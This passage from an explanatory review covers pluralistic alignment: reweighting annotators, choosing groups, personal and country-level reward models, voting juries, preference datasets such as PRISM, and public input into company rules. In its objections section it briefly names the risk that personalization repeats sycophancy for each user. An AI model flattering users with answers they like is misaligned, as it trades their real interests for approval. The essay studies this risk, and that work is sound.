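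The team tested this on invented people from several world regions, whose "human" labels were also synthetic. Collecting 20% of the labels and training a model on the mixture achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of true labels, while a competing method achieved 50% to 59%. But the whole improvement was small, and the new method's lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of utility. In a separate test, 13 people ranked answers written for some of the invented users. They ranked this method's model about as high as the one trained on all the true labels, although the latter came first more often.

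Changing the priorities affected who benefited from the purchased labels. When the developer doubled the importance of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and set ρ to 1, that tenth received more than a third of the labels. Their utility rose by 9 to 10 points while the average fell. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced both effects. But these choices hardly affected the trained models, and mattered less than choosing informative labels. In the two regions where the team compared four settings, each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points.

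The method may also miss people whose preferences every model mispredicts in the same way. If every model predicts a 90% chance that someone will prefer an answer and the true chance is 10%, the estimated error is 0.09 but the real error is 0.73. The algorithm would then use its budget elsewhere. The method seems especially likely to miss people whose views are rare in web text, because the models were trained on similar data.

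### Who defines the groups

Several of these methods need the developer to divide people into groups, and the division can decide the result. In the 70/30 example, equal weights for two groups gave answer 1 about 88% of the output at β = 0.1. If the developer splits group A into two groups with identical preferences and weights all three equally, answer 1's share rises to 99.9%. Splitting group B instead cuts it to about 6%. For example, dividing Christians by denomination while counting all Muslims as one group would give Christians more weight.

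Population weights avoid this problem, since the shares of a divided group add up to the same total. Maximin also gives the same result if a group splits into identical halves, but it is very sensitive to small groups with unusual preferences. If the developer counts one person in a thousand as a separate group, that person can pull the answers to a question back to an even split. The formulas don't determine which groups to recognise, so the developer needs some other basis for choosing them, such as a history of exclusion or a greater risk of harm.

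Quotas for one trait at a time can also miss people who belong to several groups. A panel that is half women and half under 40 could consist entirely of young women and older men. Sana and colleagues matched seven traits separately, so their panel could have had this problem. They could not have matched every combination with 145 people, because even three categories per trait would make 2,187 combinations. Finer groups also contain fewer annotators, which makes the weights larger and the effective sample smaller.

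Grouping people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids relying on demographics, which often predict preferences poorly. The developer still has to choose the number of groups. If the developer chooses two groups but people have three distinct sets of preferences, the method will assign those with the third set to whichever reward model fits them better.

Reweighting can't represent a group with no annotators, because the formula would divide by zero. Sana and colleagues set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", since there were too few of them or their answers were too ambiguous. PRISM's participants came from several countries, and the panel wasn't limited to Americans, so a retired person from elsewhere could fill a place meant to represent older people in the United States.

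A group's views can be missing from the data even when its members are among the annotators, because annotators can only choose between the answers they see. If the model never writes the answer the group wants, its members have to pick the less bad of two others, and giving their labels more weight trains the model to produce an answer they didn't want. In that case, the developer needs to show annotators more varied answers before reweighting their labels.

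## Keeping several sets of preferences apart

Reweighting changes how much each group counts towards a single set of answers. Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to represent several sets of values instead of one blend, so that a minority can get an answer it wants without outvoting the majority.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question, often combined into one response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.

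A steerable model answers consistently with whatever perspective it is given, such as a school of philosophy or a community's outlook. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It aims for P_M(y|x) = P_G(y|x), where P_M(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_G(y|x) is the share of population G that would give that answer.

In the 70/30 example, members of group A choose answer 1 in 90% of cases and members of group B in 20%. The three forms would then give these results.

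| Approach | What the model gives | Users who get the answer they would choose |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, β = 0.1 | Answer 1 to nearly everyone | 69% |
| Range of reasonable answers | Both answers to everyone | 100%, but alongside the other answer |
| Steering by group | Answer 1 to group A, answer 2 to group B | 87% |
| Matching the whole population | Answer 1 to a random 69% of users | 57% |
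| Matching each group | Answer 1 to 90% of group A and 20% of group B | 78% |

Giving both answers works well for opinions but badly for many matters of style. If answer 1 is brief and answer 2 is detailed, a response with both is too long for the people who wanted brevity.

Steering serves the most users with a single answer, but it still fails the 13% who disagree with their own group's majority. Separate reward models would not fix this, because preferences can also collapse within a group. At β = 0.1, a model trained only on group B's labels would give answer 2 about a million times as often as answer 1, even though group B chooses answer 1 a fifth of the time.

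Matching the whole population serves individual users worst, but it suits other purposes, such as testing a survey before sending it to real people. It can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equal groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50/50 split. They therefore argue that any claim of pluralism should state whose preferences it refers to. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only four tested whether a model covered a population's range of views, and none did so for separate countries or subgroups.

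Ordinary preference training seems to move models away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to opinion surveys, with zero meaning identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after fine-tuning and preference training. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26. Most other models in the test showed the same change, though these models are now several generations old.

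### Personal rewards built from shared parts

Training a complete reward model for every user would take far more data than most people will ever supply. A cheaper method assumes that people care about the same few qualities but to different degrees. Person n's reward is then a weighted sum of K shared components:

r_n(x, y) = w_n1 · v_1(x, y) + … + w_nK · v_K(x, y).

Suppose one component measures brevity and another measures reassurance. Answer 1 scores 2 for brevity and 0 for reassurance, and answer 2 scores 0 and 1. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 1 and reassurance a weight of 0.5 gives the answers total scores of 2 and 0.5, and so has an 82% chance of preferring answer 1. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1.5 gives them total scores of 0.4 and 1.5, and has a 25% chance of preferring answer 1. In practice, an algorithm learns the components and the weights together from many people's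 choices, and the components may not correspond to qualities that people have names for.

Once the components exist, the developer needs to estimate only K weights to add a person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites earlier research in which ten comparisons per person were enough. Freedman uses these personal reward models to form a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As people's values change, the developer collects a few new comparisons, estimates weights for new jurors and retires the old ones, without retraining the components.

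This procedure keeps preferences apart only until the vote. If a jury mirrors the annotators in the 70/30 example, answer 1 wins and everyone gets it. Unlike a pooled reward, though, the procedure lets outsiders see who was on the jury and how it voted, and the developer can change the voting rule without retraining. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff voting, partly because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result.

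Freedman tested the idea on invented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-picked weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. The test was easy because the simulation used the same six concerns to generate people's choices and to estimate their weights.

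The voting rule mattered most for juries that mixed the centuries. On questions about gender equality and marriage, rules that count first choices usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite answer, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule usually picked the 20th-century jury's. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. Preferences that are kept separate therefore still have to be combined, but the choice of method is visible.

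Telling a model about a user's preferences also doesn't guarantee that its answers will match them. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images for particular users. Even when the models were fine-tuned and the prompt described each user's preferences, they often gave the answer that was most popular among all users. With ordinary fine-tuning, 34% of one model's answers were errors of this kind, and only 44% matched the user's preferences.

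Lyu and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting each preference into a shared average and a personal difference from it, then giving rare preferences more weight in training. Errors that favoured the popular choice fell to 12%, and accuracy rose to 67%. The test covered only 50 human users and multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Still, the results suggest that a majority's preferences can dominate even a system designed to keep users' preferences separate, unless training specifically preserves the differences.

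### Separate models for countries and communities

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using human ratings from PRISM. The researchers started with a general reward model and looked for pairs of responses where a country's participants disagreed with it. They could then drop the pairs where both agreed, since the general model already predicted those choices.

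They also gave less weight to strong disagreements. If r is the general model's score, a pair's weight is

min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/T), 1),

where T controls how quickly the weight falls. With T = 1, a pair counts fully if the general model agrees with the participant, 37% if it scores the chosen answer one point lower, and 5% if it scores it three points lower. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

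Both steps can distort a group's preferences. Suppose the general model has learned the pooled reward in the 70/30 example, and the developer trains a model for group B. With the weights alone, each choice of answer 2 counts as 0.45 of a choice, so group B appears to prefer answer 2 by 64% to 36% instead of 80% to 20%. The filter alone, at its default setting, removes every choice of answer 1, so group B appears to prefer answer 2 unanimously.

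The results show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of choices that the reward models predicted correctly, averaged across the seven countries. The team started from two general reward models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3. The "distinctive pairs" are those where participants disagreed with the general model.

| Training on a country's data | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, distinctive pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
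|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 0 by definition | 62.6 |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points with the older OpenAssistant model but did worse than it with Tülu 3, where using the weights alone gained less than 0.2 points. Oh and colleagues regard low accuracy on the distinctive pairs as partly desirable, because they don't want a country's model to adopt that country's most extreme opinions. Some of those pairs are also bound to reflect careless ratings. But a model for Chile that gets fewer than a third of Chileans' distinctive choices right is still mostly a general model, and the weighting treats distance from the mainstream as a reason for doubt, much as reliability weighting does with annotators.

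A modular system keeps preferences apart in separate language models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called Modular Pluralism, in which a base model works with models for particular communities and another model summarises their answers. The summary could still leave out or soften a community's view. The paper instead proposes training one small model to produce the whole range of views. That avoids running several models for each question, but it puts the views back into one set of parameters, where it is harder to check which community each view belongs to.

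### Collecting a wider range of preferences

All these systems need a record of who made each choice, which many older preference datasets lack. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants were asked to choose some topics that mattered to them and some that people around them disagreed about. For Britain and the United States, the team matched participants to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that countries with many online workers wouldn't dominate. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

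Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, people who were not men tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group chose. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than with a representative group, but non-white Americans were less satisfied. A skewed sample can therefore look like an improvement if the developer checks only the average.

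Even the model that Americans most often rated highest came first only 45% of the time, though each person compared at most four models at once. Better sampling could help a developer find that model, but more than half of users would still have preferred another.

Recruiting a wider range of people is not enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Twenty-one language models then answered the same questions. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.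 That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone preferred an ordinary Llama answer to the three specially written ones.

A person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but annotators can't choose one if the model offers only secular replies. Four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

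The change had a large effect on training. The team fine-tuned Llama models to follow each of four sets of values, with another language model choosing the preferred answers. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models matched the intended values little better than the originals did, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With candidates that one model had deliberately varied, they beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a model can learn different values than of whether people would like the results.

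The team used varied candidates to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which should make it easier to estimate personal rewards. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on the same prompt. However, the annotators came from a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

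### Asking the public to help write the rules

Companies can also consult people about rules instead of individual answers. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, the list of principles behind constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the public's preferences partly overlapped with the company's constitution.

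The team then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the public version showed less social bias on the BBQ test and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Both models were experimental, and the effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), this research led to one new principle, which encourages respect for disability rights.

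OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, a document that defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). According to *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read a series of sensitive prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

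Average agreement of 80% could hide a group that the Spec serves badly. The average would be 80% if four-fifths of participants agreed with the ranking 95% of the time and the rest only 20% of the time. OpenAI focused on participants' shared preferences and left their disagreements for later research.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the results into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It said the accepted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec, but reported no test of whether a deployed model behaved differently after these changes. Both companies' exercises therefore most clearly affected written rules, and it is unknown how much they changed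 the answers users receive.

### Objections and replies

People missing from the data are also missing from a pluralistic model. Even when ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights, they only locate that person among the components the model already has. If the components are brevity and reassurance, no combination of weights can express a wish for religious language. Freedman's mathematical limit on how far a jury can drift from current values likewise covers only the part of people's values that the original components can represent. To include a new group properly, a developer may have to relearn the components from data that include that group.

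Group labels can also turn into stereotypes. Oh and colleagues warn that a model for a whole country may hide its internal minorities, and their own data from Chile, Mexico and Israel were in English. Using a person's own choices is usually better when they are available, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels mainly to define and check whom a model represents. But a new user has made no choices yet, so a system must guess from labels or start with a default.

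Personalization could isolate people from views they don't share. It could also repeat the sycophancy problem for each user, since a personal reward records what someone likes, not what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues note that people may want humanlike models despite evidence that these can cause harm. Early choices could also compound, because if a system mostly shows someone the kind of answer they chose before, their next choices will seem to confirm the first ones.

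Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles, entrenched values and manipulation are dangers, but argues that developers can manage them by letting users personalize a model only within common safety limits. This is convincing for style, because a user who always gets short answers loses little contact with other people's opinions. On political or moral questions, a safer design might personalize length and tone but still present the full range of views. Safety limits alone wouldn't ensure that range, because a one-sided answer can still meet them.

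Questions of fact need different treatment. If answer 1 in the 70/30 example is the correct dose of a drug and answer 2 is a dangerous one, matching the population gives the dangerous dose to 31% of users, and steering by group gives it to everyone in group B. Sorensen and colleagues exclude such cases by distinguishing correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify, from reasonable ones. They also suggest stating how much support each view has, to avoid false balance. But their definition counts an answer as reasonable if enough people agree with it, so a popular misconception could qualify when the evidence against it is strong but not conclusive, and someone still has to decide which questions are open.

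The most basic objection is that the developer keeps most of the power. Many users will never change a model's settings, and the developer chooses the defaults, the limits on personalization and the people it consults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public input as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, yet OpenAI's own reviewers had the final say. One reason for such a review is that participants judged single conversations and couldn't see risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political persuasion. But if the company can overrule a public consultation, people can influence its decisions without having authority over them.

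*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should recognise contested cases and pass unresolved ones to an accountable process. In a pilot, four models answered 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information, and only 14% of their responses handled the difficulty fully. The pilot is too small to rank models, but it points to a practical obstacle, since a system can't offer several views or refer a decision to someone with authority if it doesn't notice that people disagree.

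### Comparison with reweighting

Keeping preferences apart helps most when one group dominates because it is larger. Even with perfect population weights, a 30% minority still loses to the majority, whereas a steerable model can serve both. When a group dominates because selection over-represents it in the data, separate models still need data from under-represented people, just as reweighting does.

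Keeping preferences apart can limit compounding if each group's choices train only that group's model. Group A's growing share of the data then no longer pulls group B's answers towards group A's taste. This could prevent a badly served group from leaving and losing even more influence. But each model can still reinforce its group's early choices, and separation doesn't stop a running score from influencing people who see it before they vote.

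A developer can also combine these methods, for instance by reweighting the annotators within each country's model or choosing a representative jury before it votes.

| Method | Cause of dominance it addresses | Data it needs | Main cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by exposure | Selection through visibility, and compounding that depends on it | The chance that people saw each item | Unstable results when that chance is small | The developer, who estimates visibility |
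| Population weights | Selection | Annotators' groups and a census | Less reliable estimates for small groups | Whoever chooses the groups |
| Weighting the worst-off group | Numbers | Each group's preferences | Possibly lower average satisfaction | Whoever defines the groups and "worst off" |
| Range of reasonable answers | Numbers | A list of defensible views | Longer answers and possible false balance | Whoever decides what is reasonable |
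| Personal or group rewards | Numbers, and compounding between groups | Choices linked to people or groups | More data collection, and a risk of isolation or stereotypes | Users, within the developer's limits |
| Matching a population | Numbers, by keeping minority answers in proportion | A survey of that population | Many users get an answer they didn't want | Whoever chooses the population |
| Jury of personal rewards | Selection, if the jury is representative | Comparisons from each juror | Several candidate answers to write and rank for every prompt | Whoever chooses the jury and voting rule |
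| Public input on rules | Selection | Votes or rankings from a broad sample | Recruitment, interpretation and review | So far, mostly the company |
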